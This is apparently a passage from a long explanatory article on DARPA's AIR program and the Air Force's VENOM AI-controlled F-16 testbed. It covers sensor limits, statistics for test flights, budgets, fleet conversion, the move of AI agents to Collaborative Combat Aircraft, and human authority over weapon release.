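Sometimes the target disappears from the radar. Many radars tell an aircraft from the ground behind it by how fast each is getting closer. Fighter pilots deliberately turn at right angles to the radar's beam so that their aircraft approaches no faster than the ground does, and the radar may filter it out. The agent then has to keep estimating where the missing aircraft could be, with less certainty every second, and decide whether to search for it or deal with another threat.

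A sensor can also detect aircraft that aren't there. Suppose it checks 1,000 patches of sky on each sweep, with a one-in-1,000 chance of a false detection in each empty patch and a 90% chance of detecting a real aircraft. With one enemy aircraft in the area, a sweep produces on average 0.9 true detections and about one false one, so any single detection has only about a 47% chance of being real. A second detection in the same patch on the next sweep raises that to about 99.9%. However, the sensor detects a real aircraft on both sweeps only 81% of the time. Waiting for the second detection also lets the enemy get closer. If each sweep takes four seconds and the jets are approaching each other at 1,000 knots, the distance between them shrinks by 1.1 nautical miles.

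That calculation assumes the false detections are accidents. A decoy will appear on the second sweep as well as the first, and an agent that has learned to trust two detections in a row will trust the decoy. An enemy who learned the rule could exploit it repeatedly. Human pilots can also fall for a decoy, but many copies of one agent would all make the same mistake.

Jamming, in which an enemy floods a radar with radio noise, works best at long range. A radar's signal spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. The jammer's signal travels only one way, so it weakens with the square. When a jet carries its own jammer, its echo is therefore 25 times stronger relative to the jamming at 10 nautical miles than at 50. At the longer distance, the radar may detect only the direction of the noise.

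Infrared sensors such as the Legion Pod are immune to radio jamming, TWZ points out, and they don't warn the target, because they send out no signal. They can also help find stealth aircraft, whose shape and materials reduce their radar echo. But clouds can block their view, and a single infrared picture shows a target's direction but not its distance. GA-ASI said the Avenger worked out the distance passively, which usually means tracking how the target's bearing changes as the aircraft moves.

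Two aircraft can also work out a target's distance together by comparing their bearings to it. If they fly five nautical miles apart and the target is 50 nautical miles straight ahead of one of them, their bearings should differ by about 5.7 degrees. A one-degree error in that difference could put the calculated distance anywhere from about 42 to 61 nautical miles. The target might be within a missile's range at the shorter distance and well outside it at the longer one.

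For this to work, the aircraft have to share tracks. A track is a running estimate of where one target is and where it is going, built from many detections. When two jets report tracks a mile apart, the software has to decide whether they are two targets or two inaccurate views of the same one. If it is one target and the jets measured it independently, their errors σ₁ and σ₂ combine into a smaller one:

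$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}$$

Combining two independent estimates, each with an error of 5,300 feet, reduces the error to about 3,750 feet. If the second jet never saw the target and only passed on the first jet's track, the formula still gives 3,750 feet but the true error remains 5,300, so both agents overestimate the track's accuracy. Engineers prevent this by recording where each piece of data came from, which is harder when jamming blocks some of the radio messages.

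AIR's simulations can prepare an agent for errors that engineers have anticipated, but only flying with the real sensors will show whether those errors match the ones that occur in flight.

### From one-on-one to four-on-four

Valpiani described the flight tests as a course similar to the one human pilots take. The agents will start with basic flight operations, then move on to dogfighting, which pilots call basic fighter maneuvers. They will then fight one-on-one at increasing distances, first within visual range and later beyond it, followed by two-on-two and finally four-on-four fights. Aerospace America wrote that the tests will include electronic warfare and simulated missiles "at some point".

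Starting with dogfighting makes sense as a test of the new aircraft, even though the program is about long range and the X-62A has already flown dogfights. A pilot in the cockpit can see the other jet and judge whether the agent is flying sensibly, which is impossible when the opponent is forty miles away.

Sensors could be a problem even in a dogfight, because a fighter's radar points forward. An F-16's covers about 60 degrees to either side of the nose, and in a turning fight the opponent is often outside that area. A human pilot can look over a shoulder, but an agent with "exactly the same sensors" as the fleet can't. For long stretches, it would have to estimate the opponent's position from earlier radar data or receive it over a data link, as the X-62A did. DARPA hasn't said which. If it uses a data link, the agent will again have nearly perfect information in VENOM's first dogfights,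 and the sensors won't really be tested until the jets move further apart.

In one-on-one fights beyond visual range, the agent must also find and track the opponent, time a missile shot, and decide when to turn away from a missile it may not be able to see. The best choice depends on the opponent's plans as well as its position. A cautious agent that always stays too far away to be hit will not win.

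In two-on-two fights, each agent has a partner, which Valpiani said "adds a whole extra degree of complexity" because the agent has to communicate with the other aircraft, stay out of its way, divide targets and weapons with it, and still obey the safety and training rules. The safety pilots' job also gets harder. When two AI-controlled jets turn toward each other, each pilot has to judge what the other jet's agent is about to do, and if both pilots take over at once, they have to avoid each other.

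The number of possibilities grows quickly as aircraft are added. Two jets can divide two targets between them in four ways, including both attacking the same one, while four jets can divide four targets in 256 ways. Two-on-two involves six pairs of aircraft that could collide, and four-on-four involves 28. Valpiani said a new human pilot needs perhaps one to two years to become proficient at four-on-four. An agent can fly far more practice fights in simulation than a pilot could fly in that time, but it will use the fleet's real radios and sensors only in the air.

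Four-on-four also needs eight aircraft, and VENOM has six, so at least two would have to be something else, such as ordinary F-16s flown by people or simulated aircraft. Human opponents would probably be a better test, because they adapt and an agent can't have practiced against them in training. With simulated opponents, part of the fight would again depend on computer-generated data.

DARPA also plans to combine AIR's algorithms with "expert human feedback", according to its program page. This feedback should be most useful in the larger fights, where winning or losing is a poor guide to how well each agent flew. An agent that gives up a shot to protect its partner may have made the right decision, and an experienced pilot can recognize that from the recording even though the score doesn't reflect it.

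### The next 12 to 24 months

On August 19, 2026, Shephard reported that the move from single aircraft to several flying together, which Patrick Highland had described, would happen over the next 12 to 24 months. It isn't clear whether that is the timeline for the first two VENOM jets to fly together under AI control or for the larger fights to be complete.

AIR's planned four years end in February 2028, counting from the start of Systems & Technology Research's contract. If two-on-two flights began in late 2027, only a few months would remain for four-on-four flights. DARPA could extend the program, or skip steps if the agents do well.

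By early December, neither agency had reported progress through the sequence, and much of it may not be made public. DARPA required AIR's contractors to be cleared for top-secret work with special access restrictions, and the infrared data on the X-62A was also classified.

The July flight came before the first step on Valpiani's list, or was at most part of the basic flight operations that lead up to it. Of the abilities described here, it demonstrated only AI control of the jet and the handovers to and from the pilot. VENOM's agents have fought two-on-two and beyond visual range only in simulation. As far as the public record shows, the program has only planned for the six jets at Eglin to find an opponent with the fleet's sensors, cope with jamming or decoys, share tracks, use the weapon models and fly with an AI-controlled partner.

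## What "scalable for the operational fleet" can mean

DARPA's phrase "scalable AI development capabilities for the operational fleet" could mean three things. Developers could improve AI agents faster because they have more aircraft to test them on. The Air Force could fit the kit to many more F-16s, so that agents could fly jets in ordinary squadrons. Or agents that learned on the F-16 could go on to fly other aircraft, especially uncrewed ones. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, testing on the six jets at Eglin could produce an excellent agent for drones even if the Air Force never fits the kit to another F-16.

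The July announcement best supports reading "scalable" as faster development. In its opening paragraph, DARPA calls VENOM infrastructure "designed to enable rapid, scalable combat AI development across the joint force". "Scalable" again describes development, and "designed to enable" is a more modest claim than "demonstrates" in the subheading. At the end, DARPA says AIR will "scale in-flight testing to multi-ship operations", meaning more aircraft in each test. Only the sentence about transforming standard fleet aircraft concerns wider conversion, and it gives no number, date or squadron. DARPA presents the move to uncrewed aircraft as a later result of the tests.

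Earlier descriptions of the two programs are also consistent with a goal of faster development. DARPA's original call for AIR proposals asked for test equipment that would let AI mature rapidly and keep evolving, according to Inside Defense. The U.S. Air Force says it funded VENOM to speed up testing of autonomy software, alongside a proving ground for AI experiments at Eglin. Victoria Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, said the plan was to fit six F-16s with a safety box where engineers could "drop in autonomy code", as quoted in Sandboxx's *Project VENOM*.

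### Six aircraft instead of one

Aviation Week & Space Technology reported that Maj. Gen. Evan Dertien, who commanded the Air Force Test Center in 2024, named "multiple aircraft" as the first thing VENOM would provide. ACE had shown the need for more than one. DARPA planned to finish ACE in 2024 with two-on-two dogfights between full-size aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Seeks Increased Funding For X-Planes In 2024*. No published account describes such a fight, and the X-62A is the only fighter that ACE's agents are known to have flown.

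All six VENOM jets are at Eglin, but they may not all be ready for an AI agent. DARPA wrote in July 2026 that a "group" of F-16s had been converted, and Aerospace America wrote of a "handful". That same month, The Aviationist described the modification of all six in the future tense. If only three have been converted, the program has half the capacity that six jets would provide, and some of those three will be in maintenance on any given day.

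The number of tests that can run at once also depends on the kind of fight. If AI controls every jet on one side and the opponents are ordinary F-16s or simulated aircraft, six VENOM jets can fly six one-on-one fights, three two-on-two fights, or one four-on-four fight. The advantage over a single research jet therefore shrinks in the larger fights that AIR was created to study, although a single jet could fly those only with simulated partners.

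Frequent flights should also be easier with VENOM jets than with drones. Uncrewed aircraft such as the XQ-58 face more restrictions, according to Aviation Week & Space Technology. A pilot can fly an F-16 through normal airspace to a military range, hand control to the agent there, and fly the jet home afterward.

However, adding aircraft shortens only the flying. Gregory Search described months of planning before the X-62A's flights, and engineers also have to analyze the data and revise the agent afterward. Suppose a hypothetical round of testing takes ten weeks of planning and analysis and six weeks of flying with one aircraft. Using six aircraft could cut the flying to one week, which would shorten the round from 16 weeks to 11 and let the team complete about 45% more rounds in a year.

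The jets are also old. The first to arrive was a 32-year-old F-16C that had belonged to the 16th Weapons Squadron. Aviation Week & Space Technology expected the fleet to provide test capacity "for decades to come". That may be possible, because a fighter's wear depends more on how much and how hard it flies than on its age, but some of these airframes would be over 50 by then.

### Counting flights without a failure

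The clearest benefit of extra aircraft is that engineers can collect evidence about an agent's reliability sooner. Suppose an agent fails on a fraction *p* of its flights, where a failure means that the pilot had to take over unexpectedly. If the flights are independent, the chance of *n* flights in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers can then ask how high *p* could be before such a run became too unlikely to believe. With the usual cutoff of 5%, the answer is

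$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This value of *p* is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation works well for about 30 or more flights. After 300 flights without a failure, engineers could say with 95% confidence that the agent fails on fewer than about 1% of flights.

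ACE provides a realistic pace for the X-62A, since it completed 21 test flights in about ten months, or 2.1 a month. If each VENOM jet flew as often, six would make about 12.6 flights a month:

| Upper bound on failure rate | Flights needed without a failure | One aircraft | Six aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 months | 2.4 months |
| 5% | 60 | 29 months | 5 months |
| 1% | 300 | 12 years | 2 years |
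| 0.1% | 3,000 | 119 years | 20 years |

At that pace, the six jets would make about 240 flights between July 2026 and February 2028, when AIR's planned four years end. If every flight used the same agent and nothing went wrong, the bound would be about 1.3%. But DARPA plans to test several agents. If three agents shared the flights equally, each would get 80, and the bound for each would be about 3.8%.

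With one failure in *n* flights, the upper bound is about 4.7/*n*, so the team would need about 474 flights in total to bring the bound back to 1%. The extra 174 flights would take about 14 months at 12.6 flights a month.

The table also assumes that the flights are independent, but flights on the same afternoon may not be. If six jets fly identical software in identical fights in the same weather, a fault that appears on one will probably appear on all, and the flights won't reveal faults that occur only in different weather. In the extreme case, the six flights count as one, and the one-aircraft column applies. Engineers can avoid much of this dependence by giving each jet a different starting position, opponent or time of day.

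Every change to the agent also makes the count less informative, because the earlier flights tested different software. If developers update an agent once a month, six aircraft give each version about 12 or 13 flights. Even with no failures, the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 21% on the failure rate. One aircraft would give each version only two flights, for a bound of 78%. The extra jets help a lot, but a team that keeps improving its agent will never know very precisely how reliable the current version is. ACE's team reprogrammed its agents almost daily and used flights to find faults, so a long run of flights without a failure would have been a poor measure of its progress.

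Engineers can still use some of the evidence from an agent's earlier flights after a software change. Nearly all of it still applies if they only correct a spelling mistake on a display, but if they retrain the agent's neural network, even slightly, they can't be sure which behaviors have changed. They can run both versions through the same simulated fights and look for differences, though this will miss any that depend on something the simulator gets wrong.

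A new scenario causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent flies 300 times without a failure, but 270 of the flights are easy intercepts and 30 are hard dogfights. The upper bound on its failure rate is 1% for all the flights together but 10% for dogfights alone. The flights give no bound for a fight against jamming at fifty miles, which the agent has never flown.

The flights provide more evidence about the kit than about any one agent, because the kit can stay the same while agents are replaced. Every flight tests its connection to the jet, its limits and the pilot's switch. After two years at this pace, engineers might know a good deal about whether the kit lets a pilot take back control, but little about the latest agent.

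No practical number of test flights could show that an AI-controlled F-16 is as safe as one flown by a person. The F-16 has had roughly three serious accidents per 100,000 flying hours over its career. To show with 95% confidence that an AI-controlled jet does no worse, the Air Force would need 100,000 hours without an accident. With one-hour flights, six jets would take more than 600 years to fly that many. The case that agents are safe enough for squadrons will have to rest mostly on simulation and on limits that hold no matter what the agent does.

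### What the budgets pay for

The $132 million that Aerospace America reported covers the whole AIR program. HigherGov's *Advanced Aerospace Systems*, a summary of DARPA's budget text, lists plans for fiscal 2025 that included simulation models and agents, integration of the F-16 testbeds, and checks of the agents' performance in offensive and defensive missions. The $132 million excludes some of the kit's cost, because contractors designed the kit under ACE and the Air Force has a separate budget for VENOM.

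The published awards to BAE Systems, Lockheed Martin and Systems & Technology Research add up to $20 million, or about 15% of the total DARPA has invested. In 2022 DARPA had planned to spend $70 million on AIR's two phases, little more than half of that total. The difference may include the F-16 work, government test costs or growth in the program, but the public figures don't break it down.

AIR was a new item in DARPA's fiscal 2024 request, at $21.1 million, according to Aviation Week. DARPA later moved the work in AIR's budget line to another line, called Advanced Complex Systems, so the zero on HigherGov's page for the old line in fiscal 2026 does not indicate a cancellation.

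The Air Force's first two funding requests for VENOM total just under $67 million, according to figures in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kendall Will Fly on Autonomously-Piloted F-16 for a Sneak Peek*. Congress can approve more or less than the Air Force requests. Forces News, citing Military Times, reported an expected total of about $120 million over five years.

The Air Force first requested money for VENOM in a budget line for autonomous aircraft that work with crewed ones. The line totaled nearly $119 million, all of it for VENOM and an experimental unit that would study how drones could fit into fighter squadrons, according to Aviation Today's *USAF Plans Sensor Testing for Autonomous F-16s* (2023). The F-16s were a means of learning how to build and use such drones, known as Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The Air Force wanted at least 1,000 of them at the time, according to Air Force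 Times' *US Air Force plans self-flying F-16s to test drone wingmen tech* (2023).

None of these budget accounts contains a plan to convert more F-16s. The National Interest's *Coming Soon* reported that the Air Force didn't intend to convert the whole fleet. The Department of the Air Force's overview of its fiscal 2026 request lists the drones and the new F-47 fighter among its research priorities but doesn't mention AI-controlled F-16s. That omission is weak evidence against a plan to convert more jets, because the overview covers $249.5 billion and doesn't mention VENOM either, and the Air Force prepared the request before any modified jet had flown. A serious plan for the fleet would need its own funding in a later budget, a specified number of kits, and a schedule.

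### Fitting the kit to more F-16s

For such a plan, the Air Force would first have to choose which F-16s to convert. The aircraft come in numbered production batches called blocks, and those still flying differ in ways that matter to the kit. Block 30 jets came with analog flight-control computers, while Block 40 introduced digital ones. Blocks 30, 40 and 50 have General Electric engines, and Blocks 32, 42 and 52 have Pratt & Whitney engines, so an auto-throttle that suits one may need changes for the other. Some jets have an older, mechanically steered radar, and others have a newer, electronically steered one. The Air Force also maintains different mission software for the older and newer blocks.

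Two types each of flight-control computer, engine, radar and mission software would allow 16 combinations. Far fewer exist, because the differences tend to occur together on the same jets, but each combination the Air Force wanted to convert would need its own tests. That can take years. Block 30 jets, for example, were due to get Auto GCAS about six years after newer F-16s did. VENOM leaves the core software unchanged, which should make the work easier, but the kit still has to exchange signals with whichever computers a jet has. The agents would need attention too, since an agent trained with one radar may have learned behavior that doesn't suit the other.

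Neither agency has published the price of a kit, and the known budget doesn't reveal it. The cost of converting *N* jets is roughly

$$C = F + cN$$

where *F* is the one-time cost of design and testing and *c* is the cost of each conversion. Suppose that $90 million of VENOM's expected $120 million goes to one-time work. The remaining $30 million would then pay for six conversions at $5 million each, and 300 more would cost $1.5 billion. If the one-time share is $108 million, each conversion costs $2 million and 300 would cost $600 million. Both splits are guesses, and they fit the same public total.

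Converting the jets would also take them out of service. If each jet needed four months and technicians could work on ten at once, they would finish 30 a year and need ten years to convert 300. The Air Force would have ten fewer fighters available throughout, and some of the converted jets would be close to retirement by the time the last ones were finished.

The converted jets would also need approval for ordinary use. VENOM's ground tests were enough for test pilots on planned flights at one base. A squadron flies at night, in bad weather, with many combinations of weapons and fuel tanks, and with newly trained pilots. Engineers would have to show that the kit causes no problems in any of those conditions, even when switched off. Approving an agent would be harder still. Valpiani said in 2024 that no authority had a way to certify machine learning for flight control.

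Maintenance is easy to underestimate from a test program. VENOM has six aircraft, and test pilot Stevens credited its first flights to "a dedicated team of hundreds", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Squadrons would need spare parts, test equipment and technicians who could tell whether a fault was in the kit or the jet. After replacing part of the flight controls, they would also have to check that the kit worked with the new part.

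Cybersecurity would matter more too, because the kit lets new software send commands to the flight controls. A harmful change slipped into an agent's update could affect every jet that received it. The pilot's switch would be a strong defense if it physically cut the kit's connection, but a weaker one if it only sent a request to the kit's software, which might itself be compromised. DARPA hasn't said how the switch works.

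Squadron pilots would have to learn when to let the agent fly and when to stop it, and practice taking over mid-maneuver. They would also need to fly the jet themselves often enough to keep their skills. Unless the Air Force gave them more flying hours, supervising an agent would leave them less time to do that.

A squadron may not want the kit, because an F-16 with a pilot on board still needs a trained pilot and still risks losing one. The strongest case for conversion is that an agent could fly the jet while the pilot directed a group of drones. HigherGov's summary lists the automation of tactical tasks on piloted aircraft among AIR's goals, and Aviation Week & Space Technology described a related set of algorithms that would help pilots become mission commanders. But some of that software could just advise the pilot, which would require sensor data and a display but perhaps no connection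 to the flight controls. If so, the AI that reaches F-16 squadrons may not need most of the VENOM kit.

### What the QF-16 had already shown

The Air Force had already converted F-16s to fly under computer control in much larger numbers, as QF-16 target drones. Boeing won the QF-16 contract in 2010, and one of the jets first flew with nobody on board in September 2013. The Air Force planned to buy more than 100. Boeing took retired jets out of storage, repaired them and added equipment that lets controllers on the ground direct them. A QF-16 can take off, fly programmed maneuvers and land with an empty cockpit, but a pilot can also fly it from the cockpit. By comparison, a person flew the VENOM jet's takeoff and landing in July 2026.

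Controlling a standard F-16 with electronic commands was not new, and neither was converting F-16s in quantity. DARPA's claim that VENOM shows fleet aircraft can be transformed is therefore original only in what the computer does after the conversion. According to TurDef's *USAF Plans for Autonomous Flight Tests with F-16 Fighters*, the QF-16 had less ambitious goals for autonomy. People decide where the QF-16 flies and which maneuvers it makes, and it doesn't need to find an enemy or work out how to beat one. A VENOM agent is supposed to do both using the jet's own sensors.

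The QF-16 also had an easier safety problem in one respect. The Air Force expects to lose target drones, often by shooting them down, so it can accept failures that would be disastrous with a pilot on board. It mostly has to protect people on the ground and in other aircraft, and the QF-16 carries an explosive charge that can destroy it if controllers lose command, which isn't an option in a VENOM jet with a pilot on board. The QF-16 is good evidence that industry could produce a kit for a hundred F-16s, but much weaker evidence about whether the Air Force could approve one for a hundred squadron pilots.

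### Sweden's software route

Saab took a different approach when it put Helsing's agent, Centaur, on the Gripen E in 2025. It had designed the jet to separate the flight-critical software, which keeps the aircraft under control, from the mission software, which handles sensors, weapons and tactics. Engineers can therefore change the mission software often without proving again that the jet is safe to fly, as long as the boundary between the two works properly.

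The F-16's designers in the 1970s had no reason to plan for an AI agent, so VENOM tries to get a similar benefit by using the kit to add a boundary from outside. Putting a proven agent on a second Gripen E should mostly involve loading and checking software. On the F-16, technicians also have to install an auto-throttle, wiring and the rest of the kit in every jet. Saab's design is therefore easier to extend to a whole fleet, though Sweden has ordered only 60 Gripen Es and hasn't announced that it will put Centaur on all of them.

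The Swedish flights also limit what DARPA can call new, since they came first and already involved long-range combat. But Centaur's success doesn't show that an older fighter can accept such an agent without having its software redesigned. The July flight is evidence that the F-16 can, at least for basic flying. VENOM also has more aircraft, as neither Saab nor the X-62A's operators have announced a group of six fighters set aside for testing AI agents. Once all the jets at Eglin have the kit, their number will be the program's most distinctive feature.

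## Moving the AI from F-16s to uncrewed aircraft

DARPA plans to hand AIR's agents to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program, through which the Air Force is buying uncrewed jets to fight alongside its crewed fighters. James Valpiani told Aerospace America that this would happen after the agents finished flying on the F-16s and the DARPA program ended. The 2022 call for proposals included a move to drones within AIR itself, so DARPA may have dropped that stage or may still fit it in at the end.

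The pilot of a nearby fighter gives a CCA general orders, and the CCA's software determines how to carry them out. The drones are meant to carry extra missiles, scout ahead and jam enemy radars in places where the Air Force would rather not risk a person.

### What the Air Force is buying

On June 17, 2026, the Air Force ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury (the prototypes are called the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A). The companies will build a total of at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The price is classified, but Col. Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programs, said it met the goal of a third of the cost of an F-35, or less than about $30 million. At that price, 150 aircraft would cost up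 to $4.5 billion.

Ryan (2026) reported in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* that by the end of July, the first Fury built in Ohio had left the production line and General Atomics had begun manufacturing its own design. In September, the Air Force raised its near-term plan to at least 500 CCAs by 2032, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Fleet Of At least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*. The Air Force eventually wants about 1,000.

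The Air Force asked Congress for $2.5 billion for fiscal 2027 alone, nearly 19 times what DARPA has put into AIR. Tabor, Cropsey and Niemi (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in *Air Force, Force Structure and Modernization Programs* that the money would pay for the first production lot, software licenses, equipment that lets F-22 pilots direct the drones, and development of the first version (Increment 1) and the second.

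The Air Force buys the software that plans and fights the mission separately from the aircraft. It chose six companies whose software it can license for six years: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also received money for a six-month competition, which should end around mid-December 2026. One or two of them will go on to a second six months, and the Air Force doesn't appear to have eliminated anyone yet. It plans to pick a main supplier for Increment 1 by summer 2027, according to the Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. It will pay the full license fee only for software that gives its crews what they need.

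### What changes when the agent leaves the F-16

The coming F-16 flights, which Valpiani called "kind of the final step in proving out the technology", will leave at least one more step for an agent meant for a drone, because the agent will have learned to fight in an aircraft with different engines, wings and sensors.

An agent has to know what its own aircraft can do before it can judge when to attack and when to run. In a level turn, the heading changes at a rate of

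$$\omega = \frac{g\sqrt{n^2-1}}{V}$$

where *V* is the speed, *n* is the number of g and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 700 feet per second, an F-16 pulling 5 g turns around in about 13.9 seconds. A drone that can hold only 4 g at that speed, an invented figure, needs about 17.6 seconds. If an agent has learned from the F-16 how long it can wait before turning away from a missile, it will finish the turn 3.7 seconds late in the drone. A missile flying at 2,000 knots covers about two nautical miles in that time.

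Retraining in an accurate simulator of the drone should correct this mistake. Retraining could also teach the agent maneuvers that VENOM has to forbid, since g can build up as fast as the airframe allows when there is no pilot to injure. But the software that carries out the agent's commands also needs the right settings for the drone, as the BVR Sim experiments showed.

Even two drones of the same type may carry different sensors. The YFQ-44A has a bay in its nose that can hold a radar, an infrared sensor or electronic warfare equipment, according to Army Recognition. An agent that learned to fight with the F-16's radar might have to fly a drone that has only an infrared sensor.

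A small difference in accuracy can also lead an agent to fire when it shouldn't. Suppose a missile's radar will find a target that is within 3,000 feet to either side of where the launching aircraft predicted. If the prediction has a standard error of 1,500 feet, the missile will find the target about 95% of the time. If the standard error is 3,000 feet, it will find the target about 68% of the time. An agent that has learned to assume the F-16's accuracy will waste missiles on an aircraft whose predictions are less accurate. If the agent receives the size of the error along with the position, it can wait to fire until the estimate improves.

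The drone's computer could be slower than the one in the VENOM kit, or just different. An agent that makes 50 decisions a second has 20 milliseconds for each. If its network needs 15 milliseconds on one computer and 30 on another, it will miss every deadline on the second. That second computer would still be fast enough for an agent that makes ten decisions a second. Neither the kit's processor nor the drones' is public, so it is hard to say whether this will be a problem. Developers can shrink a network to make it faster, but then they have to test it again.

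The largest change is that nobody is on board. A VENOM pilot can switch the agent off without using a radio, whereas a person supervising a drone depends on a data link that an enemy will try to jam. The drone's software has to handle failures of the link, the engine and the sensors. The Air Force has hired Merlin Labs to work on this for its common autonomy standard, including software that detects faults and recovers from them, according to Flying's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy*.

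A drone's software also has to handle takeoff and landing, which test pilots did for the agent at Eglin. This can be hard even for an experienced drone maker. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff in April 2026, and General Atomics stopped flying the type for about six weeks until it had a software fix. AIR's agents, however, shouldn't have to learn to take off or land.

### The common software architecture

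The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is a set of government-owned rules for how autonomy software and an aircraft exchange information. Under A-GRA, the aircraft's manufacturer supplies "flight autonomy," which keeps the aircraft flying, and another company can supply "mission autonomy," which handles tactics, according to slides in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025). Prus reported in *U.S. Air Force selects Anduril Lattice mission autonomy software* that Anduril counts takeoff, level flight, navigation between set points and landing as flight autonomy.

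Suppose the drone needs to be at 30,000 feet, 20 miles north of a target. The mission software sends that request in the standard format, and the manufacturer's software works out the throttle and control-surface settings. The same request should work on another drone, though that drone's software will carry it out differently. Saab divides the Gripen E's software in a similar way, but A-GRA is meant to work across aircraft from competing companies.

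This division suggests which parts of an agent could move most easily:

| Part of the agent | Portability | What may have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing targets among aircraft | High | Assumptions about speed, fuel and missiles |
| Estimating where other aircraft are | Medium | Sensor types and the size of their errors |
| Choosing maneuvers | Medium | Turn rate, acceleration and g limits |
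| Moving the stick and throttle | Low | Almost everything, since the manufacturer's software does this |

AIR's agents could be easier to move than ACE's for this reason. An ACE agent needed fast, precise control of one aircraft to win a dogfight, while an agent fighting at long range can do much of its work by choosing headings, speeds and when to fire. But VENOM's agents may still command the stick directly, as ACE's did on the X-62A, and neither agency appears to have said whether the VENOM kit follows A-GRA. If it doesn't, someone will have to rewrite the agents' inputs and outputs before the agents can fly a CCA.

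There is good evidence that the standard can connect software to different aircraft. In February 2026 the Air Force was testing Collins's Sidekick software on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's Hivemind on the YFQ-44A, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. A YFQ-44A later switched from Hivemind to Anduril's Lattice during a flight. Hivemind has also flown another aircraft, Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ, through a combat patrol and a target engagement. The news summaries on the Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* describe both tests.

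That page also claims that developers can move autonomy software between aircraft "in hours rather than months". The clearest published example is more modest. An official told Military Embedded Systems that the time needed to replace the interface through which a person controls the software had fallen from four months to under five hours in the lab. Loading software quickly doesn't mean it will fight well. Nobody has published how much Shield AI had to retrain or adjust Hivemind between aircraft, which would be the most useful figure for judging how AIR's agents might perform after a similar move.

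The U.S. Air Force published A-GRA in July 2026 and said in *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* that it lets developers update mission software "without impacting airworthiness". That is plausible if the flight software rejects any request that would endanger the aircraft. But separating mission software from flight software does not prevent an airworthy drone from attacking the wrong target.

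### The drones' first tests with fighters and missiles

CCAs first flew alongside crewed fighters in the summer of 2026, but the fighters' pilots didn't control them until early October, when an F-22 pilot gave one YFQ-44A what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives." The drone's software flew the maneuvers and carried out simulated combat tasks, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). The F-22 will be the first fighter to direct CCAs, and the Air Force is considering others, including the F-16.

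In an earlier test, an F-22 pilot controlled an MQ-20 drone through a tablet and a computing module added to the fighter, TWZ reported in *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. This is further evidence that F-16 pilots could direct drones without most of the VENOM kit.

Both CCA designs have now fired a missile. The YFQ-44A went first, launching an inert AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, reported that the YFQ-42A followed in November, launching its missile from inside its fuselage over the China Lake range in California. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, points out that the YFQ-44A has to carry its weapons under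 its wings, where they make an aircraft easier to detect by radar.

Both tests used digital targets, which existed only as data. The YFQ-42A's shot was also "at a digital target" (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). The tests showed that a missile could leave the drone safely and that a person's order could reach the weapon. They didn't show that the drone could find an enemy aircraft with its own sensors or hit one. Still, CCAs have released real missiles, while VENOM's plans mention only simulated ones.

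### The first version or a later one

AIR's agents will probably come too late to be used in the first CCA software. The Air Force wants a supplier whose own software is ready for initial service by summer 2027, but AIR's four-year program is scheduled to end in February 2028.

DARPA's earlier work is more likely to have influenced Increment 1. Shield AI, which supplied some of ACE's agents, is now one of the three finalists. Whether Hivemind on a CCA uses anything those agents learned is not public. The Air Force may not need the X-62A's dogfighting skills first. According to FlightGlobal, the mission software will initially only use air-to-air weapons, take instructions from human pilots and send them sensor data.

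After 2027, an AIR agent could still reach uncrewed aircraft in several ways. The Air Force could buy one as an update to aircraft already in service, since the six-year contracts run to about mid-2032. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman are in both AIR and the CCA software pool, so either could put what it learns at Eglin into a product the Air Force can license. Systems & Technology Research, the only company publicly known to have continued into AIR's second phase, isn't in the pool, so it would have to work through a company that is or wait for a new contract. An agent could also go into Increment 2, whose schedule fits AIR's better.

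VENOM could still help the first version indirectly. If agents at Eglin misread a real radar in a way that hadn't shown up in simulation, CCA developers would want to know immediately. Shephard reported that the results are expected to inform "existing and future" military AI programs, which is less specific than saying the agents themselves will be handed over.

AIR's agents may never fly a CCA. Defense officials call the gap between a successful research project and a purchase the "valley of death". The supplier that wins in 2027 will have its own long-range tactics and little reason to replace them with DARPA's unless DARPA's are clearly better. Tabor and colleagues don't mention AIR when they describe what the CCA money would buy, though this is weak evidence because the handover is at least a year away. So far, the plan is based on program managers' statements rather than a published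 contract or budget.

### Who may order a shot

The Air Force says CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons", according to Defense Daily's *YFQ-44A Fired AMRAAM In Recent Test In Mojave Desert*. TWZ reported that when the YFQ-44A fired a missile, Anduril's software received a track of the target, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage it, and the aircraft fired. The operator was presumably on the ground, since no fighter pilot had yet controlled a CCA in flight. No published account describes a fighter pilot ordering a drone to fire a real missile.

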